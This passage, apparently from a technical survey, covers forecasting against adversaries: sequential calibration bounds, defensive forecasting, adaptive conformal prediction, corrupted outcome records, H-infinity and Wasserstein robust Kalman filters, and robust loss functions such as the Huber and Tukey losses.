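3. Chance adds some more. In a group of n rounds, the number of events typically differs from its expected value by at most about √n/2. The sum over all groups is largest when the groups are equal in size, and it then comes to ½√(N/T) per round.
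4. If T is at least N³, chance also adds at most 1/(2N), so the expected error is at most 1/N per round.
5. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy of the opponent. By von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games, the forecaster also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them.

With N = 10 and 1,000 rounds, rounding and chance each add at most 0.05 to the error per round, so that error is at most 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 takes a million rounds. In general, the total error over T rounds is of order T^(2/3).

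The last step is surprising because it goes from "for every opponent there is a good strategy" to "there is a strategy that is good for every opponent". Hart points out that this inference is usually a fallacy, since every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of all children. It is valid here because the game is finite and the players may randomise. The proof shows only that the strategy exists. Hart recommends Foster and Hart's *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) as the simplest source for a procedure that a forecaster could run.

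### How small the error can be

An opponent can force an error of order √T just by tossing a fair coin each round, because the number of heads typically misses T/2 by about √T/2. For two decades, √T and T^(2/3) were the best known lower and upper bounds. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) raised the lower bound to T^0.528 by studying a simpler game with plus and minus signs. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) used a variant of this game to improve both bounds.

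The game has two players, the pointer and the labeller, and a row of n empty cells. In each round, the pointer chooses an empty cell. The labeller may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right, and must then put a plus or a minus in the cell. The pointer wants many signs to remain at the end, and the labeller wants few.

Each cell corresponds to a small range of probabilities. A plus means forecasts in that range have so far been too low, and a minus means they have been too high. If the event's probability in a later round lies to the left of a plus, the forecaster can repeat the old forecast, which is now too high and so cancels part of the earlier error. This is why the labeller may erase pluses to the right of the chosen cell. The signs that remain at the end correspond to errors the forecaster has not cancelled.

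Dagan and colleagues prove that the labeller can keep the number of remaining signs to order n^(1−ε) for some positive ε, and that this gives a forecaster with a calibration error of order T^(2/3 − ε/18). They also raise the lower bound to T^0.54389, using an opponent who fixes the distribution of the whole sequence in advance. Calibration is therefore harder than predicting a fair coin even when the opponent doesn't react to the forecasts.

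Their proof gives no value for ε. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, found a simpler strategy for the labeller and obtained an upper bound of order T^0.662942288. For a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, this is about 9,500, compared with 10,000 for the classical bound and 1,800 for the lower bound. The practical gain is small, and the constants could outweigh it, but the result shows that the T^(2/3) rate can be improved. Like Hart's, these upper bounds rely on the minimax theorem, so they do not give a fast algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a fast algorithm that also beats T^(2/3).

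### Defensive forecasting

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) avoids randomisation by turning a statistical test into a forecasting method. It adds a third player, Skeptic, who bets against the forecasts. A forecast of p sets the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. If the forecasts were the true probabilities, every bet would be fair, and a Skeptic who never risks debt would have at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 100. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the forecasts are bad.

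Each round has four steps:

1. Skeptic announces how many tickets, S(p), they would buy at each possible forecast p. A negative number means that Skeptic would sell tickets.
2. The forecaster chooses p.
3. The opponent reveals the outcome y.
4. Skeptic's capital changes by S(p) · (y − p).

The function S must be continuous. The forecaster can then always choose a forecast at which Skeptic cannot gain:

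- If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster chooses that p, and Skeptic makes no bet.
- If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster says 1. Skeptic pays 1 for each ticket and gets back at most 1.
- If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster says 0. Skeptic sells tickets for nothing and may have to pay out on them.

There is no other case, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. For example, if S(p) = 3 − 5p, the forecaster says 0.6. At a forecast of 0.4, Skeptic would have bought one ticket and gained 0.6 if the event happened.

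To get calibrated forecasts, one needs a Skeptic who would profit from poor calibration. In a simplified version, S(p) is a weighted sum of past errors that gives more weight to errors at forecasts close to p:

S(p) = Σ over past rounds i of exp(−(p − p(i))² / 4σ²) · (y(i) − p(i))

σ sets how close two forecasts must be to count as similar. Suppose past errors at forecasts of 0.3 add up to +2, because the event happened more often than forecast, and past errors at 0.6 add up to −2. S is then positive near 0.3, negative near 0.6 and zero at 0.45, which becomes the next forecast.

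Vovk and colleagues tried this method on 1,000 random bits, and its forecasts nearly matched the running share of ones. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change, but after the second they lingered around 0.5 before rising further. This was a single artificial sequence, so it illustrates the method's behaviour but is weak evidence of its accuracy.

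Against Dawid's opponent, the forecasts approach 0.5, some slightly below it and others slightly above. The event might follow every forecast of 0.4999 and no forecast of 0.5001. The calibration error is still at least T/2, as it must be for a deterministic rule. However, when rounded to two decimal places, the forecasts are all 0.50, and the event follows about half of them.

Smooth calibration error formalizes this idea as the largest value of |Σ f(p) · (y − p)| over all functions f with values from 0 to 1 and slopes between −1 and 1. Each such f has almost the same value at 0.4999 and 0.5001, so the errors at those two forecasts nearly cancel.

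Perdomo and Recht derive an error bound of order √T from a general form of defensive forecasting. The forecaster keeps a running total A of past errors, which is a vector with one entry for each property the forecasts should have. If the new error is B, the squared length of the total becomes

|A + B|² = |A|² + 2A · B + |B|²

The forecaster picks a forecast that makes the middle term zero or negative whatever the outcome. The squared length then grows by at most |B|² in each round. If |B| is at most 1 in every round, the total error after T rounds is at most √T.

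*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) shows that no forecaster can guarantee a smooth calibration error that grows more slowly than √T, even against an opponent who does not react to the forecasts. Forecasters can already achieve this rate, so the best growth rate is known for smooth calibration, but not for ordinary calibration.

A forecaster can make smoothly calibrated forecasts also do well under the ordinary definition by rounding each one at random to a neighbouring point on a grid, keeping its expected value the same. With a spacing of 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. Perdomo and Recht bound the error at each grid point, but not the sum over all of them. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) connects the two approaches more generally by spreading Skeptic's bets over nearby forecasts,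 which makes the bets continuous.

### Calibrated but useless

Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters on days that alternate between rain and no rain. One says 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry day. The other always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score, the average squared error, distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency in its group. The refinement part is the average variance of outcomes within the groups, and it is low when the forecaster sorts the days well. Both forecasters have a calibration part of 0, but the refinement part is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

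Sharpness, meaning how close the forecasts come to 0 or 1, is valuable only in forecasts that are also calibrated. The forecaster that repeats the last outcome is as sharp as possible but wrong on almost every day of this sequence.

A limit on regret can rule out a forecaster who always says 50%, but only if the experts used for comparison include a better one. When outcomes alternate, an expert that predicts each one correctly has no loss, so the constant forecast has a regret of 2,500 over 10,000 rounds under squared error. If every expert makes a constant forecast, 0.5 is the best of them and its regret is zero.

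Perdomo and Recht show that one defensive forecaster can achieve smooth calibration and low squared-error regret against all linear rules up to a given size, with both errors of order √T. If the rules can use yesterday's outcome, one of them is "1 minus yesterday's outcome". That rule predicts the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... perfectly, so a forecaster with this guarantee cannot keep forecasting 0.5 on it.

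Another remedy starts from somebody else's forecasts. An earlier version of Foster and Hart's paper, *Calibeating* (2022), proves that a forecaster can be calibrated and also beat another forecaster's Brier score by the entire calibration part of that score, up to a small error. Suppose the other forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 before every rainy day and 0.2 before every dry day. The resulting Brier score is 0.04, all of it from poor calibration. A forecaster who groups the days by these probabilities can learn that rain always follows 0.8 and never follows 0.2, and bring the score close to 0.

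### Intervals that adapt to their misses

For quantities such as temperature, conformal prediction builds intervals with a chosen coverage, such as 90%, around the forecasts of any model. The simplest version records how far past forecasts were from the outcomes. If 90% of these distances were at most 3 degrees, the next interval is the new forecast plus or minus 3 degrees. The coverage guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally likely. A trend breaks this condition, and an opponent can also break it by manipulating the data.

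Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the condition by adjusting the intervals after each outcome. Let α be the target miss rate and α(t) the rate that the method uses in round t. The interval's half-width is the 1 − α(t) quantile of past distances, so a lower α(t) gives a wider interval. After each round,

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − err(t))

where err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss and nine hits cancel exactly.

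Adding up the updates over T rounds gives the coverage guarantee. If M is the number of misses, then

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ · (αT − M)

The left side cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1. When α(t) is below 0, the interval is infinite, so it cannot miss and α(t) rises. When α(t) is above 1, the interval is empty, so it always misses and α(t) falls. Since no step is larger than γ, α(t) stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Rearranging the equation gives

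|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With a starting value of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the right side is 0.905/50, or about 0.018. The realised miss rate therefore lies between about 8.2% and 11.8% for any sequence of outcomes.

The same equation gives a tighter limit on excess misses, which usually matter more than too few misses. Excess misses push α(t) down, and it can fall only from 0.1 to −0.005. This allows at most 0.105/0.005 = 21 misses above the expected 1,000, or a miss rate of 10.21%. The wider limit applies to too few misses, because α(t) can rise much further than it can fall.

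Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility. They fitted a standard volatility model to the previous 1,250 trading days and measured coverage over 500-day windows. The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals strayed far from the 90% target, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed close to it. The main comparison exaggerates the typical difference, because it shows only four of the 12 stocks tested, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them. The adaptive method did well on all 12.

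### Correct coverage from infinite and empty intervals

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one, because it holds only on average over the stream. A forecaster can achieve 90% coverage without looking at any data by repeatedly issuing nine infinite intervals and then an empty one. Perdomo and Recht find that the simplest defensive forecaster for quantiles does much the same, since it predicts only the lowest or highest possible value.

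The adaptive update itself behaves this way if the step size is too large. With a target of 0.1, a starting value of 0.1 and a step size of 10, a hit raises α(t) by 1 and a miss lowers it by 9. If the first interval is a hit, α(t) rises to 1.1 and the next interval is empty. That miss lowers α(t) to −7.9, and eight infinite intervals follow before it returns to 0.1. If the first interval is a miss, nine infinite intervals follow. Either way, every ten rounds contain exactly one miss and at most one useful interval. Yet the bound on coverage error over 10,000 rounds is about 0.0001, compared with 0.018 for the sensible step size, so a small coverage error is not evidence that the intervals are good.

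One fix is to require correct coverage within separate groups of rounds, much as calibration does for probabilities. This rules out the trick of issuing infinite intervals in some rounds, because coverage in those rounds is 100% instead of 90%. Perdomo and Recht give a forecaster that meets such requirements for quantiles. The groups may depend on both the forecast and the available inputs. The forecaster randomises between two close values, and their proof assumes that outcomes do not concentrate too heavily at any one point.

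Another repair is to limit regret under a loss that also depends on the interval's width. Quantile loss, for example, increases with each endpoint's distance from the outcome, and increases faster when the outcome is on the wrong side of that endpoint, so an infinite endpoint has infinite loss.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study methods that should work both for arbitrary sequences and for independent draws from one distribution. They show that very tight limits on long-run coverage can make the coverage of successive intervals swing up and down when the draws are independent. With looser limits, a method can keep its guarantee against an opponent and still match ordinary conformal prediction on independent data.

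Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, considers a forecaster who must keep the number of misses within a budget at all times. This requires wider intervals than usual, even if the forecaster knows the data's distribution. The minimum total extra width grows as log T if one measures its expected value at a single time known in advance, but as √T if one picks the worst time in hindsight.

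The update of Gibbs and Candès needs to see each outcome, but other recent methods work when some outcomes are missing. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) studies a forecaster who learns the outcome only when it falls inside the predicted set. It treats each candidate set as an option in a repeated game and derives long-run coverage from low regret. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the forecaster sees an outcome only by requesting it, and tries to keep coverage high, sets small and requests few.

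### When the outcome record is false

Like regret, these guarantees describe how well the forecasts match the recorded outcomes, even if some of those outcomes are false. If k of the T recorded outcomes are false, the number of true misses differs from the number of recorded misses by at most k. In the earlier example, the true miss rate of the adaptive intervals is therefore within 0.018 + k/T of the target, or within 0.068 if 500 of 10,000 outcomes are false. Calibration error has a similar limit, because each false outcome changes one count by 1, so k of them change the total by at most k.

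These limits keep a few false outcomes from distorting the long-run averages much, but the record doesn't show the distortion. Suppose it rains on 200 of 1,000 days and someone falsely records 100 of the dry days as rainy. A forecaster who always says 0.3 is perfectly calibrated on the record, but the true calibration error is 100, the most that 100 false outcomes can cause.

Methods that adjust to their past errors also adjust to false errors, which occur when the recorded outcome is wrong. Suppose an adaptive interval for the Paris maximum on 15 April 2026 had run from 17 to 20 °C. It contained the afternoon peak of 18.8 °C, but the official 21.9 °C would have counted as a miss and lowered α(t) by 0.0045. The method would have needed nine hits to raise it back. If false misses made up 9% of all rounds, the intervals would widen until only about 1% of rounds were true misses. For normally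 distributed errors, the intervals would then be more than 50% wider than necessary.

An attacker who hides misses does more harm, because the intervals become too narrow. If the attacker replaces every second missed outcome with a value inside the interval, the method counts only half of its misses. It then narrows the intervals until the recorded miss rate is about 10% and the true rate is about 20%. Checking coverage against the same record would not reveal the problem, so the forecaster needs an independent source of outcomes. Even with a correct outcome record, neither guarantee limits how far a single forecast can move when someone alters its history window. Bounding that movement requires a certificate.

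## Opponents with a limited budget of disturbance

Many real disturbances are neither independent noise nor outcomes that an opponent picks freely. If a coefficient in the model is slightly wrong, for example, small errors can keep pushing the forecast in the same direction. Two theories represent such cases with an opponent who may do anything but incurs a penalty for it. In H-infinity filtering, the penalty depends on the energy of the disturbances, meaning the sum of their squares. In distributionally robust forecasting, it depends on how far the opponent moves probability away from a reference distribution. Both theories have led to modified versions of the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for normally distributed noise.

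### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter tracks a quantity that nobody observes directly. Take the autoregressive series with a coefficient of 0.8, and suppose that every reading contains some measurement noise:

x(t+1) = 0.8 · x(t) + u(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

Here x is the true value, u is a real disturbance to the process, v is measurement noise and y is the reading. The filter's formulas assume that u and v are independent with mean zero and known variances, both 1 in this example. The filter stores a forecast f of the current value and a variance P for the error of that forecast. Each round has three steps:

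1. Compute the weight k = P/(P + 1).
2. Correct the forecast to f + k · (y − f).
3. Multiply the corrected value by 0.8 to get the next forecast, and set the next P to 0.64 · P/(P + 1) + 1.

P settles at 1.37 and k at 0.58. If the forecast was 0 and the reading is 5, the corrected value is 2.9 and the next forecast is 2.3. No forecaster has a lower average squared error when the disturbances are normal and the assumed variances are right.

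### An opponent who pays for energy

H-infinity filtering makes no assumption about how the disturbances are distributed. The opponent chooses the initial error, every process disturbance and all the measurement noise. The forecaster wants to keep this ratio low:

Σ (x(t) − f(t))² / [ (x(0) − f(0))²/P(0) + Σ u(t)² + Σ v(t)² ]

P(0) is a positive number that sets how much of the opponent's budget an error in the first forecast uses. The minimax problem is to find the forecaster that minimizes the largest ratio the opponent can reach.

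Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath (1996) give the solution for general linear models in *H∞ Optimality of the LMS Algorithm*. There is usually no formula for the smallest achievable ratio, so one picks a bound g, checks whether a filter can meet it, and tries again with a lower one. For the series above, the filter differs from Kalman's in the weight, which becomes k = Q/(Q + 1) with Q = P/(1 − P/g), and in the next P, which becomes 0.64 · P/(1 + P − P/g) + 1. A filter that meets the bound exists only if P stays below g. As g grows, both formulas approach Kalman's.

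The long-run values for this series are:

| Bound g | Weight k | Average squared error, ordinary noise | Largest energy ratio | Effect of one false reading of +5 on the next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Kalman) | 0.58 | 1.37 | 2.77 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.51 | 1.84 | 3.5 |
| 1.64 (the limit) | 1.00 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 4.0 |

At the limit, the filter multiplies the last reading by 0.8. Its error is u − 0.8v, and the square of that error is at most 1.64 · (u² + v²). Compared with the Kalman filter, it cuts the largest ratio by 41% and raises the average squared error on ordinary noise by 20%.

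The last column of the table shows that a filter called "robust" can still be vulnerable to some errors. The Kalman filter does worst when a steady push on the process coincides with noise that partly hides it, such as u = 1 and v = −0.46 in every round. Its forecasts then lag by 1.83, against 1.37 for the filter at the limit. Giving the readings more weight reduces this lag but makes a single false reading more harmful. An H-infinity filter of this kind therefore suits a forecaster who doubts the model more than the instrument.

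### The least-mean-squares algorithm

Hassibi and colleagues are best known here for a result about forecasters that learn their coefficients as data arrive. Suppose that each new value is d = h·w + v, where h is a list of known inputs (such as the last ten readings), w is a list of unknown fixed coefficients and v is a disturbance. The least-mean-squares algorithm, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960, keeps an estimate ŵ and updates it after each value:

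ŵ ← ŵ + μ · h · (d − h·ŵ)

This is online gradient descent on squared error with a constant step size μ. Engineers had long regarded it as a cheap approximation to least squares. Hassibi and colleagues proved that it is an exact solution to the H-infinity problem. If μ · |h|² stays below 1, then for any disturbances at all

Σ (h·w − h·ŵ)² ≤ |w − ŵ(0)|²/μ + Σ v²

The energy of the forecast errors thus never exceeds the energy of the disturbances, which include the initial error in the coefficients. The forecast errors are measured from the undisturbed value h·w, not from the recorded value d.

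To see why, let e be the forecast error h·(w − ŵ). One update changes the squared distance |w − ŵ|² by −2μe(e + v) + μ²|h|²(e + v)². Because μ|h|² is below 1, this change is at most μ(v² − e²). Each e² is therefore at most v² plus the amount by which |w − ŵ|²/μ fell in that round, and these falls add up to at most its starting value.

No forecaster can guarantee a ratio below 1, because the opponent can choose v so that every recorded value agrees with the forecaster's first guess. The forecaster then has no reason to change the coefficients, and the error in each round is as large as the disturbance. If the inputs do not die out, the initial error's contribution to the ratio becomes negligible and the ratio approaches 1.

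Hassibi and colleagues compared least mean squares with recursive least squares, which is the Kalman filter applied to fixed coefficients. They used one coefficient, random inputs of +1 or −1, a step size of 0.9 and up to 50 observations. The largest ratio stayed at 1 for least mean squares, but for recursive least squares it was above 1 and grew with the number of observations. The worst disturbance for recursive least squares opposed the true signal early on and then stopped. Recursive least squares gives each new observation less weight than the one before (about 2% by the fiftieth), so it corrects the early errors slowly. Hassibi and colleagues concede that such disturbances are "rather contrived and may not happen in practice".

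The ranking reverses on ordinary noise. With a noise variance of 1, the squared error of the estimated coefficient after 50 observations is about 0.02 for recursive least squares and 0.82 for least mean squares, because the large steps of least mean squares keep moving the estimate with the noise. A step size of 0.1 reduces the least mean squares error to about 0.05, but the initial error then has a weight of ten in the bound. Too large a step size breaks the condition on μ and removes the guarantee. At 1.5, the largest ratio was much worse for least mean squares than for recursive least squares.

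The result extends to neural networks only in a weak form. In *H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation*, Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath show that ordinary gradient training keeps the ratio close to 1 if the network starts near the right parameters and the disturbances are small enough.

Being optimal in this sense doesn't make a rule useful. If the estimate may use the current reading, a rule that just copies the reading has an error equal to the noise, so it also keeps the ratio at or below 1. Hassibi and colleagues call this rule "of no practical use" and recommend choosing among the optimal filters by a second criterion. With normal disturbances, least mean squares also minimises the expected value of an exponential function of the total squared error, which penalises rare large errors heavily. Such filters lead to the second game because they also minimise the worst average error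 over a set of probability distributions close to a reference.

### An opponent who moves probability

Distributionally robust forecasting starts from a reference distribution, such as the past records weighted equally. The opponent may replace it with any distribution within a stated distance, called the radius, which is the opponent's budget. The forecaster minimises the largest average loss the opponent can cause.

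The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The type-2 version is the square root of the smallest average squared distance among all plans for moving the probability. Suppose one forecast gives 20 °C a probability of 0.9 and 30 °C a probability of 0.1, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The plan with the smallest average squared distance moves a probability of 0.1 from 20 °C to 30 °C. That average is 0.1 · 10² = 10, so the Wasserstein distance is about 3.2 °C. For two normal distributions of a single quantity, the squared type-2 distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

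With 100 past records and a radius of 0.5, the squared movements can total at most 25, so the opponent can move every record by 0.5 or a single record by 5. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) contrasts this limit with Huber's contamination model, which limits the share of false records but not how false they are.

Other distances give the opponent different powers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same outcomes, and an opponent limited by it cannot use outcomes that have zero probability under the reference distribution. If that distribution contains only recorded electricity prices, the opponent can make the highest price more frequent but cannot produce a higher one. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2026) regard this as a serious limitation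 when conditions change.

### The Wasserstein Kalman filter

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering*, play this game at every step of a Kalman filter. The reference is the model's predicted joint normal distribution of the true value and the reading. The opponent picks any normal distribution within a radius ρ of the reference, and the forecaster picks a rule for estimating the true value from the reading. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that neither player gains by moving second, that the best rule is a linear function of the reading plus a constant, and that solving a convex optimisation problem gives both players' choices.

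For a single value and a single reading, the problem reduces to a short formula. If the rule gives the reading a weight k, then

worst root-mean-square error = √m(k) + ρ · √(1 + k²)

where m(k) = (1 − k)² · P + k² is the average squared error under the reference. The second term arises because moving the true value by a and the reading by b changes the error by a − k·b, which is at most √(1 + k²) times the distance moved. It acts as a penalty on the weight. For P = 1.37, a radius of 1 lowers the best k from 0.58 to 0.44, and a very large radius brings it close to zero, so that the rule ignores the reading.

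The running filter can behave differently, because it carries the worst-case error into the next round. This makes P larger, and a larger P raises k. In the example series the second effect is stronger:

| Radius ρ | Weight k | Average squared error, ordinary noise | Squared error the filter reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Kalman) | 0.58 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.37 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 3.93 |
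| 3 | 0.83 | 1.47 | 16.9 |

The point forecasts lose little accuracy, about 7% even at a radius of 3. The probabilistic forecasts degrade more, because at that radius intervals based on the filter's own variance would be more than three times as wide as ordinary noise requires.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues tested the Wasserstein filter on an artificial system with two hidden values, in which one coefficient differed from the model by a random amount. They ran each filter 500 times, with 1,000 periods in each run. When the coefficient was off by at most about 0.1 and changed in every period, the robust filters did about as well as the Kalman filter. When it could be off by up to about 1, the Wasserstein filter was clearly better than the Kalman filter and somewhat better than one based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, they reported each robust filter at the radius that gave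 the lowest long-run error in the test. A forecaster has to choose the radius beforehand and may not do as well.

### Results on electricity data

Al Taha and Bitar (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk*, forecast the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices on PJM, a US wholesale market. They fitted linear rules to data from May and June 2013 and tested them on July, which they chose because its price spikes were higher than any in the training data. One rule minimised the worst-case average squared error, and the other minimised the worst-case average over the worst 1% of cases. The second rule had a lower tail error in the test at every radius from 0.00001 to 100,000. For both rules, a small positive radius gave a lower tail error than no protection.

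Al Taha and Bitar describe the resulting loss of accuracy on days with more typical prices as modest, but they give no figure for it. Their evidence is also thin because July has only 31 days, so the average error over the worst 1% of days is the error on the single worst day.

Wen and Yang trained neural networks to forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, the emissions per kilowatt-hour. The training data were 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, and the 14 test sets came from other years or from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The mean squared error, averaged over the test sets, was 0.0450 for standard training, 0.0342 for a Wasserstein method, 0.0288 for a Kullback–Leibler method and 0.0163 for their own method, in which the opponent controls a generative model that must stay close to the training data.

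Part of this gain has little to do with defending against an opponent. Standard training with extra data from a generative model had an error of 0.0271, lower than either of the older robust methods. On California in 2022, the test set closest to the training data, standard training had an error of 0.0183, compared with 0.0073 for the Wasserstein method. Such a gap on almost unchanged data suggests that the standard model was poorly fitted.

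The Wasserstein method's advantage also depended on the kind of noise. When Wen and Yang added independent normal noise to the test data, the method's error was 20% lower than that of standard training. With smooth noise that drifts up and down, its error was less than 10% lower.

### Does protection cost accuracy?

The usual objection to both games is that preparing for the worst case makes forecasts worse on ordinary data. This must be true if the reference model is exactly right, because the Kalman filter is then the best forecaster and any change to it can only add error. The two tables above show that, for one series, the loss of accuracy grows with the degree of protection.

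In practice the reference is an estimate. Al Taha and Bitar had only 61 days of data to learn how 24 prices depend on 48 inputs, and a rule fitted to so few days will pick up chance patterns in the sample. A penalty on large weights, like the second term in the Wasserstein formula, limits this overfitting, so a small budget can improve accuracy even if nothing shifts. The electricity studies do not isolate this effect, because one tested on a month with exceptional spikes and the other tested only on different years and places.

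Another response changes what the opponent maximises. *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite Horizon* (2024) lists regret-optimal filters, which aim to balance ordinary performance and robustness by limiting how much worse they do than an estimator that can also see future readings.

### Choosing the budget

Al Taha and Bitar suggest choosing the radius by cross-validation, which means fitting the forecaster with several radii and keeping the one that does best on data held out from the fitting. For time series, the held-out data should come later than the training data, as the data will when the forecaster is in use. The method prepares a forecaster for the kinds of change in the held-out periods. If those periods were all calm, the chosen radius will tend to be too small for a crisis.

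One can also measure how far the distribution has moved in the past. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) sets a separate limit on the Wasserstein distance between each past period's distribution and that of the coming period. If the distribution moves by at most 0.1 a month, for example, data from last month are within 0.1 of today's distribution and data from ten months ago are within 1. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead trains a model to set the radius from current conditions, so the radius can be larger on days that are hard to predict.

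Some of the measured distance between two datasets is due to chance. Two samples of 100 readings from the same normal distribution will typically have means about 0.14 standard deviations apart. A larger distance also does not always mean a larger error. In Wen and Yang's data, Queensland in 2021 was farther from the training data than Queensland in 2023 (0.31 against 0.20), but the standard model's error was lower in 2021 (0.070 against 0.095).

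A forecaster who cannot estimate the size of the likely shift may do better without a fixed radius. Robust satisficing sets an acceptable loss and then minimises how fast the loss can exceed it as the distribution moves away from the reference. Like the H-infinity ratio, it limits harm per unit of disturbance. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares robust satisficing with the fixed-radius approach and finds that it can work better when the direction of a shift is known but its size is very uncertain.

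If the radius that sets the budget is too small, the true distribution lies outside the set and the guarantee does not cover it. A radius that is too large protects against conditions that will never occur, which makes intervals needlessly wide or gives the reading almost no weight in a single estimate. In H-infinity filtering, a bound that is too strict is at least easy to notice, because P reaches g and no filter exists.

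A budget for deliberate tampering is harder to set, because past drift doesn't limit what an attacker will do. With 100 records, a radius of 0.5 covers one record that is off by 5. If an attacker moves that record by 50, the radius must be 5 to cover it, which also allows the attacker to shift all 100 records by 5 each.

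## Robust loss functions and what they do with a false value

Unlike the Wasserstein games, robust statistics allows a small share of the records to be false by any amount. Its main tool is the loss function, which determines how much a false value can affect the fitted forecaster.

### The pull of an error

Let r be the outcome minus the forecast. Five common losses are:

- **Squared loss:** r²/2. (Halving it does not change which forecast is best.)
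- **Absolute loss:** |r|.
- **Huber loss** with threshold δ: r²/2 if |r| is at most δ, and δ · (|r| − δ/2) otherwise.
- **Tukey's biweight loss** with cut-off c: (c²/6) · (1 − (1 − r²/c²)³) if |r| is at most c, and c²/6 otherwise.
- **Quantile loss** at level τ: τ · r if the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − τ) · |r| if it is below.

The slope of the loss at r is the pull of that observation, meaning how strongly it draws the fit towards itself. At the best fit, the pulls from above and below balance. The table gives the pull of an outcome above the forecast:

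| Error | Squared | Absolute | Huber, δ = 2 | Tukey, c = 7 | Quantile, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

As a false value gets further from the model's prediction, its pull on the fit grows without limit only under squared loss. Under Tukey's loss, the pull rises at first, then falls to zero at the cut-off.

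### Five readings, one of them false

Suppose a forecaster predicts a constant and must learn it from the readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60, the last of which is false.

Squared loss gives the mean, 20. At that value the false reading pulls up by 40, and the four good ones pull down by 11, 10, 10 and 9. Absolute loss gives the median, 10. Huber's loss with a threshold of 2 limits the pull of the 60 to 2, so the estimate m satisfies

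(9 − m) + (10 − m) + (10 − m) + (11 − m) + 2 = 0

and m is 10.5. If the false reading were 600, the mean would be 128, but the median and the Huber estimate would not change.

The threshold should depend on the spread of the good readings. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives the usual values as 1.345 standard deviations for Huber's loss and 4.685 for Tukey's. With these values, both losses are 95% efficient on clean, normally distributed data, meaning that they need about 100 readings to match the precision of the mean of 95 readings.

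False values also distort the standard deviation, which is 22.4 for these five readings. With that value, Huber's threshold would be 30 and the estimate would be 17.5, hardly better than the mean. A safer measure of spread is the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation of normal data. The distances are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 50, so their median is 1, and the two thresholds are about 2 and 7.

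With a cut-off of 7, Tukey's loss gives an estimate of exactly 10. The 60 adds the same constant to the loss for every estimate below 53, so it has no pull there. The total loss also has a minimum at 60, where the other four readings have no pull. The total is about 9.1 at 10 and 32.7 at 60, so 10 is the better estimate, but an algorithm that moves downhill from 55 will end at 60. If it starts at the mean of 20, it will not move, because every reading is more than 7 away. Starting from the median avoids both problems in this example.

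An attacker who knows that the forecaster uses Tukey's loss would choose a false reading closer to the others than 60. A reading of 13, for example, is close enough to still affect the Tukey estimate, and moves it to about 10.5.

### Influence function and breakdown point

Two measures describe how an estimate responds to false data. The influence function gives the effect of adding a very small share of data at a value x. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, defines it as

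IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)F + t · Δ(x)) − T(F)] / t

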